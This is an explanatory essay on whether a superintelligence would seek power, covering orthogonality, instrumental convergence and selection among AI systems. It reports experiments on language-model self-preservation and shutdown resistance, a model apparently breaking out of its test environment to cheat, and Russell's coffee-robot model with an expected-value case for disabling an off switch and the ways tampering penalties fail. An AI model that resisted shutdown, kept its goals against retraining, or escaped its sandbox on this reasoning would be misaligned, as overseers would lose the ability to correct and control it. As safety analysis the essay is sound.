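# Does a superintelligence's lack of desire for power make it safe? Intelligence, power-seeking and the argument from natural selection

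## What is the dispute about?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. None exists yet. Researchers disagree about how dangerous one would be, and much of the disagreement is about whether it would try to gain power over people. Some scientists think it would have no reason to. They see intelligence and the desire to dominate as separate traits that occur together in humans because of how humans evolved, so a machine that never evolved could be highly intelligent without wanting power.

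Two arguments oppose this view. The first is that a machine may seek power as a means to almost any goal, without wanting it for its own sake. The second is that competition among many AI systems would favour those that gain power, whatever their designers intended.

The best-known defender of the reassuring view is Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning, the technique behind present AI. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he is certain that machines will one day match humans in every domain, including science, but he expects people to keep giving them orders. He was no less confident in October 2026, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026). Hinton, by contrast, thinks that machines will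 come to protect their own survival.

Some researchers reject the term "superintelligence". Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that it comes from science fiction, and that occasional speculation about it is harmless but letting it dominate public debate does harm. But the arguments about power concern what such a machine would do if somebody built it, so a person can assess them without believing that anybody will build one soon.

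### The reassuring argument

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador gave the argument its standard form in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. It runs in four steps:

1. Intelligence does not bring with it a desire for power.
2. So a superintelligence need not have that desire.
3. A superintelligence without the desire will not seek power.
4. So people are safe from it.

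By intelligence, Zador and LeCun mean being able to learn things and to use what one has learned to reach a goal. Intelligence in this sense does not determine what the goal is. They compare it to horns, which help an animal dominate others but do not produce the urge to do so. They suggest that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. They argue that natural selection built the goal of survival into the nervous systems of even the simplest organisms, but AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

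"Safe" here means only safe from a takeover that machines undertake without human orders. Zador and LeCun rule out such a takeover, but in the same essay they warn of AI weapons, lost jobs and failures in systems on which lives depend.

Two steps in this argument matter more than they seem to. The first is from the claim that a superintelligence *need not* desire power, which establishes only a possibility, to a conclusion about actual machines. This step requires that their builders leave the desire out and that nothing else put it in. Zador and LeCun support it by pointing to the absence of natural selection and to human control over the goals. The second step is from lacking a desire for power to not seeking power. Zador and LeCun give no separate argument for this step in their essay. They ask why an AI would want to take over the world, answer that it would not, and treat the matter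 as settled.

LeCun also offers a different reassurance that is easy to confuse with this one. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he called an AI takeover science fiction at a press event in Seoul. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and that progress comes gradually, in many fields. This is a claim about ability and pace, and even if it is true of every machine now running, it leaves open what a superintelligence would do.

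### Goals, power and the desire for power

An agent, in the broad sense, is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result. A woman hurrying to catch a train is an agent. The AI industry uses the word more narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes AI agents as systems designed to pursue goals with tools such as a memory, a web browser and control of a computer. Users often state the goals in ordinary language, and the agent can search the web, write software or make purchases with little supervision.

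Agents want some things for their own sake, which philosophers call final goals, and other things because they help achieve those goals, which philosophers call instrumental goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which supplied much of the vocabulary of this debate, gives the example of filling in a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake. People do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with what they care about, such as their children or their hobbies.

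In this dispute, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, a good reputation, a master key and a free afternoon are all forms of it. An agent desires power if it wants power for its own sake, as a male elephant does, loosely speaking, when it fights for dominance. An agent seeks power if it behaves in ways that gain or keep power, whatever its motive.

People can seek power without desiring it. If two people stand for chair of a residents' association, one may love being in charge while the other wants the lift mended and knows that the chair controls the repair budget. Only the first desires power, but both are seeking it. Both campaign for votes and would be sorry to lose, so a rival faces the same difficulty with either. Their motives may show later, if the second is happy to resign once the lift works.

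### The orthogonality thesis

The first step of the reassuring argument is what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, at right angles ("orthogonal") to each other, where nearly every point stands for an agent that could exist. For example, a very intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about making paperclips.

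Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He deliberately leaves out wisdom and moral insight, and a reader who counts them as part of intelligence will find the thesis much less plausible. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, and the thesis is only about that kind of ability.

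The most serious objection comes from ethics. There may be moral truths that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and that nobody can fully grasp without being moved by them. If so, great intelligence would bring good goals with it. The objection fails if David Hume was right that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom thinks the thesis can survive even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override what it learned about morality, or it might plan flawlessly but lack some other faculty needed to grasp moral truths.

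He attaches some limits to the thesis. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, because the goal would not fit in its memory. A brilliant mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay brilliant for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not how hard it would be for engineers to give a superintelligence a particular goal.

The two sides agree so far that intelligence and goals are separate. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who rejects fears of a robot takeover, as saying that goals are extraneous to intelligence, which is very nearly Bostrom's thesis. But they draw different lessons from this. If intelligence does not bring ambition, it does not bring kindness either. Bostrom concludes that engineers could perhaps build a superintelligence that values human welfare, but that one that values only the decimals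 of pi is no less possible and probably easier to build.

### How present AI systems get their goals

If goals do not come with intelligence, they must come from something else, which in present AI systems is mainly training. These systems are networks of simple processing units joined by connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network an enormous quantity of material, much of it from the internet, and have it predict what comes next in a text. When it predicts badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The resulting model can continue almost any text much as a person might. In post-training, developers refine the model, partly with further examples to imitate and partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers,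 each answer receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores may come from people or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of whether the answer is right. Developers then turn the finished model into an agent by connecting it to tools and memory.

The "reward" in this procedure is a number used to adjust the weights, not something the machine enjoys. Developers do not code goals into the network directly. They score what the model does, and any goals it may develop are by-products of that scoring and of the human writing it learned from. People would have to use this process, at least with present methods, to set the goals that Zador and LeCun speak of. This does not trouble LeCun, who pointed out at the Seoul event, according to 박's account, that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous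 answers.

### Where the opposing arguments strike

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. Similarly, people with very different goals all file tax returns. Someone who accepts the claim can grant that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for power, and that a particular superintelligence has no such desire, but still expect it to seek power. It could seek power as a means to something else, like a candidate who stands for election only to get a lift mended.

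Hinton said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it must survive to do what people asked. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied in the same essay that people do not behave like this. Someone asked for a cup of coffee does not begin by gathering the world's resources and making sure that nobody can stop them.

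The argument from selection starts from a different place, and it needs a definition from biology. Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more copies than others. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

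- **Variation:** the members of a population differ from one another.
- **Inheritance:** offspring tend to resemble their parents in whatever affects survival and reproduction.
- **Unequal copying:** some variants survive and reproduce at higher rates than others. Biologists call the rate a variant's fitness.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population will change. The conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. Lewontin stresses that cultural inheritance would work just as well as genetic inheritance. And two strains of bacteria in a flask with more food than they can use will still undergo selection if one divides faster, because the faster strain's share of the population keeps growing.

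Things can evolve without being alive or wanting anything. Lewontin describes experiments in which the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the chemical building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies it, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme occasionally made mistakes, which produced variants. When a substance that hinders copying was present, the original molecule doubled in number every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. Starting from equal numbers and with enough material, the resistant variant would outnumber the original by about forty thousand to one after an hour. Without the substance, both doubled every minute and neither had an advantage. Which variant is fitter therefore depends on its surroundings.

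Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies the three conditions to AI systems, which differ from one another, descend from earlier systems and spread at unequal rates as companies adopt some and drop others. Zador and LeCun infer that machines will lack the urge to dominate because they never went through natural selection. Hendrycks answers that selection may act on them from now on, so a population of AI systems that starts out harmless may not stay that way. He also disputes the conclusion that people are safe. Even if one developer builds a superintelligence with no interest in power, others may build systems with fewer ethical constraints, and if those do better in competition, they will shape events instead of the harmless one.

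Instrumental convergence is a claim about how a single capable agent would reason, while selection works on populations and, as the RNA example shows, requires no reasoning. Mitchell's coffee example is a reply to Hinton and does not rebut Hendrycks, who could accept everything she says about how an agent pursues a task and still ask which agents companies will copy.

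## Why think a very intelligent machine would not want power?

LeCun gave the most compact statement of the reassuring view in a 2023 Twitter post, where he called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about AI and human extinction. He traced the wish to dominate to evolution, which made humans a social species with a hierarchy and gave some of them a drive to climb it. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves have similar drives. Orangutans are very clever but not social, and LeCun said they have no such drive. On this account, the drive comes from living in social groups, and a machine that has never lived in one has no reason to have it.

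The post also compares machines smarter than people to human staff. Politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, but the leaders still make the decisions, and most of their staff don't want to replace them. LeCun said that people will design AI to be like such staff. Humans would remain the "apex species", which he defines as the species that sets the agenda.

Zador and LeCun made a similar point about elephants in Scientific American. They wrote that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups with no clear order of rank, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes presumably differ little in intelligence, so something else must explain the fighting, and they suggest testosterone. They add that if people had descended from elephants, people might think of intelligence mainly as an aid to cooperation.

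Steven Pinker has defended the same view for more than a decade. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He found it telling that they never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, an extract from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he compared the fear of a takeover to a worry that jet planes will one day swoop down and seize our cattle because they fly better than eagles. He argued that a designed mind could just as easily resemble the shmoos of an old American comic strip, ingenious creatures that barbecue themselves for people to eat.

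Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford University, goes further in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He thinks that AI systems do not want anything, and that a superintelligence would sit and wait for instructions. His example is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. OpenAI had disabled the usual safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks. Once out, the model finished its task and reported the results, which Kaplan takes as evidence that it had no goals of its own. An opponent could accept all of this and still worry that the model gained access nobody had meant it to have, purely as a means to its task.

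### Is the biology right?

The orangutan example is weaker than LeCun suggests in his post. He and Zador mention in their essay that male orangutans occasionally fight over females, so a mostly solitary life does not rule out contests for dominance. Researchers have studied the broader claim, that intelligence and rank are separate, more systematically in other animals.

Langley, van Horik and colleagues (2018), in *Group social rank is associated with performance on a spatial learning task*, kept 18 male pheasants in a pen with 16 females and ranked the males using 367 chases, threats, pecks and retreats. They also tested 15 of the males in an arena with two tunnels, one blocked and one leading out. Each bird had 14 trials to learn which tunnel led out. Higher-ranking males chose correctly more often. A one-standard-deviation rise in rank score multiplied the odds of a correct choice by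 about 2.8. High-ranking birds were no quicker to start, so motivation does not seem to explain the result.

Earlier studies of dominance and cognition had mixed results. Langley and colleagues list starlings, mice, meadow voles and mountain chickadees as species in which dominant animals did better on tests of learning or memory. In long-tailed macaques, subordinates made fewer errors, and several other studies found no relationship.

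Rank and cleverness can therefore be related, but these studies measure the rank an animal holds, whereas LeCun's claim is about wanting rank. A clever pheasant may win more contests than a less clever one without wanting to compete any more than it does, which would fit Zador and LeCun's comparison of intelligence with horns. The direction of causation is also unclear. Clever animals may rise in rank, or high rank may bring better food, less stress and more chances to learn, as *The relationship between social rank and spatial learning in pheasants, Phasianus colchicus* points out. Low rank might even encourage cleverness. *Exploring individual variation in associative learning abilities through an operant conditioning task* mentions subordinate baboons that run ahead to reach food before a dominant animal arrives.

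The appeal to testosterone has some support, but in humans the effects are small and inconsistent. In a range of mammals, testosterone levels change with the results of dominance contests, according to *Tandem Androgenic and Psychological Shifts in Male Reproductive Effort*. Higher levels may then encourage further attempts to gain status, so testosterone and status could each affect the other. In humans, a meta-analysis summarised in *Moderating and mediating mechanisms of the association between endogenous testosterone and aggression* found a very weak link between baseline testosterone and aggression, and only in men. Experiments that give men the hormone have produced conflicting results. Nave, Nadler and colleagues (2018) report an effect in the title of their paper, *Single-dose testosterone administration increases men's preference for status goods*, but a trial with 64 men, *The Effect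 of Testosterone Administration and Digit Ratio (2D:4D) on Implicit Preference*, found no discernible influence on what men would pay for such goods.

Testosterone is not always associated with dominant behaviour either. *Testosterone promotes either dominance or submissiveness in the Ultimatum Game* studied members of an existing hierarchy playing a game in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Testosterone was associated with dominance or submission, depending on the player's rank. In *Testosterone promotes dominance behaviors in the Ultimatum Game after players’ status increases*, Inoue, Burriss and colleagues (2023) describe the hormone as fostering whatever behaviour helps a person to gain or keep status in the situation. If that is right, a person can defer to a superior and still want status, so deference alone does not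 show that the person lacks that desire. Similarly, a machine's obedience to people does not show that it has no desire for power.

LeCun also claims that the smartest people are not the ones who want to dominate. Research on personality bears on this only indirectly. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?* reports that only two of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality are reliably linked with intelligence. More intelligent people tend to be more open to new ideas and experiences (correlations of about 0.25 to 0.33) and slightly less prone to distress (about −0.10 to −0.15). Neither trait is a desire for power. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, however, reports a correlation of −0.24 between cognitive ability and agreeableness. That would account for only about 6% of the variation in agreeableness, and being disagreeable is not the same as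 wanting to rule.

The biological evidence broadly supports the claim that intelligence does not produce a drive for rank, though it is more mixed than the essays suggest. But all of it concerns rank within a species, while LeCun's post draws a conclusion about which species will dominate. Humans have power over orangutans, yet the people who clear orangutans' forests to plant oil palms are not competing with them for rank.

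### From "need not" to "will not"

If intelligence and the desire for power are completely independent, a machine's intelligence is no evidence about whether it desires power. A highly intelligent machine is then as likely to desire power as any other machine, but independence doesn't determine how likely that is. For example, left-handedness is presumably independent of speaking Welsh, yet many Welsh speakers are left-handed.

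Those who think a very intelligent machine is unlikely to want power argue from natural selection. Selection may well explain why humans want power, but the fact that machines did not evolve this way shows that they lack the desire only if there is no other way to acquire it. Pinker's example of jet planes is a problem for this argument, because birds acquired flight through natural selection and engineers found another way to make planes fly. Whether there is another way for AI systems to acquire a desire for power depends on how people make them, so facts about elephants cannot settle the question.

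In a recorded debate with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Pinker accepts the orthogonality thesis and calls it a fancy name for Hume's distinction between goals and intelligence. Bostrom draws the opposite lesson from the thesis, but it does not by itself make either a harmless or a dangerous machine more likely.

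Russell also told Pinker that he knew of no serious thinker on extinction risk who thought the problem was a will to dominate. Russell was worried about machines that pursue badly chosen goals very competently, and Pinker has a separate argument against that worry.

### Would a machine with one goal be stupid?

People usually illustrate the worry with stories in which engineers tell a machine to control the water level behind a dam and it floods a town, or tell it to make paperclips and it turns everything into paperclips, including people. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay for the 2019 collection *Possible Minds*, calls such stories self-refuting. They require people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. They also require a machine that can work out how to rewire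 brains but misunderstands what its makers meant. Pinker says of the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals that "it *is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to add, and he argues the same about working out what a speaker intends. In the debate with Russell he went further, calling a machine that pursues a single goal "self-evidently unintelligent".

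The argument is strong against the crudest stories. Nobody designs even a car only to go fast, as Pinker pointed out, and language models now interpret requests in context quite well. But the argument is hard to reconcile with his claim that goals are extraneous to intelligence. If goals are extraneous, so is the number of goals a machine has. A machine with ten goals is stupid if it balances them badly, but a machine with only one has nothing to balance. A machine could also understand what people want without wanting it for them, as a good confidence trickster does with his victims.

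Russell replied that it doesn't matter whether a machine has one goal or many. Its goals together amount to a ranking of possible futures, and what matters is whether people would rank those futures the same way. Designers are bound to leave things out. Nobody listing human values would think to include the colour of the sky, Russell said, but many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes. A powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever the list omits to an extreme. For example, if a delivery system weighs speed against cost but ignores noise, and a louder engine is always slightly faster for the same money, the system will choose the loudest engine available, even though it balances its two goals perfectly.

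Pinker would answer that engineers would notice the noise and fix it. He points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, as governments and engineers learned from accident statistics. This is a good reason to expect people to correct ordinary faults, but a weaker one in the case of a takeover, because people can learn from an accident only if they are still in charge afterwards. Testing beforehand can also miss faults, as Russell recalled happening when Intel tested the arithmetic of its Pentium chip on billions of examples. Still, Russell told Pinker that he did not find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity, partly because he expected early warnings.

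Pinker's other safeguard has held up less well. He wrote that without human cooperation a power-hungry machine would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". People now routinely provide that cooperation by giving AI agents control of computers and letting them make purchases.

### Selection for usefulness

An account of what shapes machines would be a better reason to expect them to be harmless, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives one. Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, starts from the fact that a living thing dies unless it keeps taking in energy and repairing itself. Natural selection therefore favoured organisms with internal signals that steer them away from danger in advance. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Organisms also had to compete for resources, which favoured selfishness and, in animals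 that live in groups, a drive for dominance.

An AI system does none of this maintenance. Data centre staff keep the electricity on, and if it failed, the model would stop and do nothing to restore it. Users supply its goals. Heylighen agrees that selection operates on AI, but says that people do the selecting and keep the systems that serve them best. He thinks this makes AI submissive, even sycophantic, rather than dominant, and he sees a danger in chatbots encouraging disturbed users in their delusions.

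Heylighen has an advantage over Zador and LeCun because he does not have to claim that machines escape selection altogether. He argues that selection pushes them towards pleasing the customer. But a machine can please its customers and gain power at the same time. An assistant becomes more useful when its owner lets it read the post, move money and sign contracts, so selection for usefulness can give power to machines that have no desire for it. Something useful to one person can also threaten another, as any weapon does. We would need separate evidence to know how far people's choices tame AI, as breeders tamed dogs.

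Heylighen makes an exception for AI agents that people allow to copy themselves. If the copies vary, selection could favour those that spread fastest, whether or not they are useful, and they might come to compete with humans for electricity. He advises against giving agents the power to replicate, so his reassurance holds only as long as people control the copying.

He also departs from the general agreement about orthogonality, which he thinks does not apply to language models. He argues that no mind can consider every option. With about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, a chess game has 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. A mind therefore needs some sense of what is relevant before it starts to think, and that sense already contains values. Language models get theirs from human writing. Asked to design a paperclip factory, a model would never propose human flesh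 as a raw material, because nothing it has read makes that a plausible next step. He rejects instrumental convergence on similar grounds. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, a machine would have to work through an endless list that includes rust, termites, earthquakes and sunspots.

Heylighen's chess example weakens his argument, because computers beat the best human players without examining anything like 10⁸⁸ sequences. A good approximation is enough. Similarly, a planner can see that money or access would be useful without first listing everything that might go wrong. His account also fits a model that continues text better than it fits an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which is scored on whether its actions work, not on whether a human writer would have thought of them.

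### Motives learned from human writing

If language models absorb values from human writing, the older argument from evolution has a gap. Evolution shaped the people who wrote the training text, and many of them wrote about ambition, rivalry and the fear of death. A model trained to continue their sentences might acquire some of their motives without having evolved itself.

Heylighen expects what a language model inherits from human text to be mostly good. Writers generally defend what their readers find acceptable, so a model given the words "Killing innocent people is" will continue with something like "morally wrong". *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) is less optimistic. It grants that everyday cooperation and politeness fill the training text, but the same text also records threats, hard bargains and conquest. On this view, fine-tuning does not remove these patterns, and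 the situation determines which of them a model reproduces.

Experiments give the worry some support. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed language models in a simulation modelled on Sugarscape, a classic program in which simple agents gather food on a grid. Although the models were given no goal of survival, all of them behaved in ways that favoured it. Some put their own preservation first, some gave up resources for the group, and some reproduced even when it left them worse off. The paper attributes this to the survival-minded reasoning found throughout human writing. In *Survive at All Costs* (2026), models whose survival was under pressure misbehaved in risky ways, and did so at a similar rate after the experimenters removed hints that pointed towards such behaviour.

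Such behaviour may be more like acting a part than having a motive. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) compared 12 models under different prompts. Longer, more elaborate prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of them, and restrictive prompts suppressed it in most. The paper concludes that the models were recombining traces of what humans have written about survival. A motive that depends on how a request is worded is unlike an animal's fear of death. But this is little reassurance if the model is an agent with tools, because an agent playing a character who fights for survival may do what that character would do.

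A rival explanation does not depend on human writing. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues that behaviour resembling self-preservation can arise as a side effect of training a system to pursue goals competently. It reports that researchers at Palisade, a group that has tested whether models resist being shut down, suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming may reward models for getting round obstacles, including instructions. The two explanations could both be true, but they make different predictions. If the behaviour comes from human writing, it should already appear in models that have had only pre-training, and it should weaken when developers filter survival stories out of the training text. If it comes from reinforcement learning, it should grow with that training, regardless of the text the model was trained on.

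These experiments concern survival and did not test for a desire to rule. Survival matters here because Zador and LeCun trace the impulse to dominate back to a survival instinct. The results undermine the inference from "it never evolved" to "it will not behave as if it had", but they do not establish that any present model wants power for its own sake.

### Guardrails and maternal instincts

LeCun relies on people designing AI to be safe, not on machines being harmless by nature. In his 2023 post, he said that people *will design* AI to be like the unambitious staff member. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* describes his proposed design, which he calls objective-driven AI. Engineers would wire the system so that it could act only to achieve the goals people give it, and only within guardrails. Some guardrails would be broad, such as subservience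 to humans and empathy. Others would be simple rules, such as not running people over, or not swinging an arm near people, especially while holding a kitchen knife. LeCun compares these hard-coded goals to the instincts and drives that evolution gave to animals.

This answer is more substantial than the argument from evolution because it explains where a machine's goals would come from. But engineers have yet to build such machines, and developers do not wire objectives into present language models, so the design gives no assurance about the systems now in use. The broad guardrails are also much harder to specify than the narrow ones. A camera can detect a person in front of a car, but nobody has a formula for empathy. Heylighen, who shares LeCun's conclusion, thinks hard-coding values is bound to fall short because people cannot put most human values into words. Unlike LeCun, who would rather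 wire the rules in, he trusts what models absorb from text.

The comparison with office staff is also weaker than it looks. Employees who do not want the top job are also restrained by the law, by colleagues who would object, and by a boss who can dismiss them. Some employees do want the job, as Stalin did when he rose to power from an administrative post in his party. Even staff without ambition may end up setting the agenda, because a leader who can't follow the papers on his desk will sign what they put in front of him.

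Hinton thinks that keeping AI permanently subservient will not work. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he said that any smart AI agent will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control. He proposed that developers give AI "maternal instincts". Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports his reason, which is that a mother with her baby is the only known case of a more intelligent party taking direction from a less intelligent one. He added that most such machines would not want to get rid of the instinct, because they would not want people to die. He has kept repeating the idea, saying that because "you can't fire your mother", people need AI mothers rather than AI assistants (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

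LeCun replied on LinkedIn that this was a simplified version of what he had been saying for years. He noted that evolution has hardwired parents to protect and sometimes defer to their young, and that as a side effect humans and many other animals also care for helpless creatures of other species. The two men agree that engineers must deliberately build good motives into machines. The argument from evolution does not help with this, because natural selection produced parental care just as it produced the drive for dominance. There is no more reason to expect one than the other in a machine that never evolved.

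LeCun and Hinton disagree about who would be in charge. LeCun compares the machine to a staff member, who takes orders from a leader and can be dismissed. Hinton compares it to a mother, whose baby can get her out of bed at night but cannot dismiss her. She decides where the baby lives, what it eats and when it goes to the doctor. Hinton's proposal would leave people in the care of machines that hold nearly all the power, and people's safety would depend on the machines continuing to love them.

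## Can a machine seek power without wanting it?

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a machine can seek power without wanting it. His short paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which much of the later debate builds on, argues that an AI system with a harmless goal may not be harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. He predicted that, unless its designers took great care, a powerful enough chess robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, even though nobody had programmed it to do any of this.

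Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests that the machine feels an urge, as a person feels hunger. He prefers to say that some instrumental goals are convergent. Achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

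### Four means to almost any end

The simplest of these goals is survival. A chess robot can't play any more games once somebody switches it off. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that if a goal takes time to achieve, stopping the agent early makes it less likely to succeed. The goal therefore gives the agent a reason to survive, even if it doesn't value its own existence. For software, survival may not require keeping a particular machine running, since an exact copy with the same goal would pursue it equally well. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes copying as a form of protection and says that agents have reason to scatter their copies so that no single accident destroys them all.

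An agent also has reason to keep its present goals. Suppose the owners of the chess robot decide to retrain it to play draughts. The robot judges possible futures by its current goal, so it would rate a future spent playing draughts poorly because it would contain very little chess. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist persuades it to burn them. Bostrom thinks the reason to preserve goals is in a sense more basic than the reason to survive, but he lists exceptions. For example, if nobody would otherwise make deals with it, an agent might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises and let others verify the change.

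Self-improvement serves most goals because a single improvement to an agent's software improves everything it does afterwards. Omohundro expected agents to remove inconsistencies from their preferences for the same reason. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, using up fuel without ending up better off. Bostrom is more cautious about self-improvement, because an agent with good advice may not need to be clever itself, and thinking uses resources. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

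Finally, nearly every goal requires resources such as energy, matter and computing time, and with good enough technology an agent could turn them into almost anything. Omohundro adds that an agent has no built-in reason to care whom it hurts in getting them. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals might keep acquiring resources indefinitely, because each addition would take so little effort. He expects less expansion from agents that lack such technology or face equally strong competitors, since they may find it not worth the effort.

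One early objection is that a chess program cannot seek power. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), an essay from a research project at Utrecht University, argues that the program's goal has meaning only within the set of chess moves it searches. Resisting an engineer is not a chess move, so no amount of computing power would lead the program to consider it. This is right about chess programs, and it shows that the argument for power-seeking depends on what an agent can consider and do, as well as on how clever it is. It offers little reassurance about an agent that writes software and controls a computer, because its options may include changing the settings that would stop it.

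Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues more generally that even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight it gives to each. Showing that it would cause a catastrophe takes further argument, because a catastrophe would itself ruin many of the goals an agent might have. Thorstad's objection doesn't dispute Bostrom's list of useful means, but it does challenge the step from "survival would be useful for this goal" to "this agent will probably fight to survive".

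### The coffee robot

Stuart Russell illustrated the argument with a robot that fetches coffee. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes him as saying, "You can't fetch the coffee if you are dead." In September 2019, he described a small mathematical model of the robot in a Facebook discussion of LeCun and Zador's essay. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion. In the model, the robot is rewarded only for delivering coffee. A person has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The best plan for delivering coffee then includes pressing the button.

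Suppose, in a milder version, that the robot can only disable its own off switch. The coffee is worth 1, and there is a 0.05 probability that the person will switch the robot off before the coffee arrives.

- If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee 95% of the time, so the expected value is 0.95.
- If the robot disables the switch at a cost of *c*, it always delivers the coffee, so the value is 1 − *c*.

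Disabling the switch is worthwhile whenever *c* is less than 0.05. Here, *c* might represent the loss of a little battery power or a delay of a few seconds. The model doesn't include survival or power as things of value.

The same calculation is an answer to Melanie Mitchell's objection that people asked for coffee do not begin by gathering the world's resources. For a person, doing so would take vastly more effort than 5% of a cup of coffee is worth. The argument is a reason to expect extreme behaviour only when extreme measures are easy for the agent or the task is very valuable.

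An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for disabling the switch. If the task is worth *V*, disabling the switch gains the robot 0.05*V*, so the penalty and any other loss from disabling it must together exceed that amount. Suppose there is no other loss and the designers set the penalty at 1, the value of the coffee. This is twenty times what they need for the coffee, but it stops working once a task is worth more than 20. On a task worth 1,000, the robot gains 50 by disabling the switch and loses 1. A penalty can therefore work in every small test and still fail on the first important task.

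Designers could instead make the penalty grow with the value of the task. A penalty equal to that value would always be enough, since the chance of a shutdown cannot exceed 100%. But the designers would still have to define what counts as interfering. The robot might lock the kitchen door, send the person on an errand, or conceal a fault that would have made her reach for the switch. Each action lowers the chance of a shutdown without the robot touching the switch, and the penalty deters only the actions the designers thought to include.

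Another remedy is to give the robot points for being off. If it scores 1 for a shutdown, the same as for delivering the coffee, it gains nothing by disabling the switch. But if it scores 1.1, its best plan is to get itself switched off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a general version of this result. As Thorstad explains it, an agent that meets six conditions will reliably prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen without one, and reliably cause a shutdown if it prefers what would happen with one. A penalty for tampering is an attempt to break one of these conditions, which is that the agent cares only about results and not about whether it has tampered with the switch.

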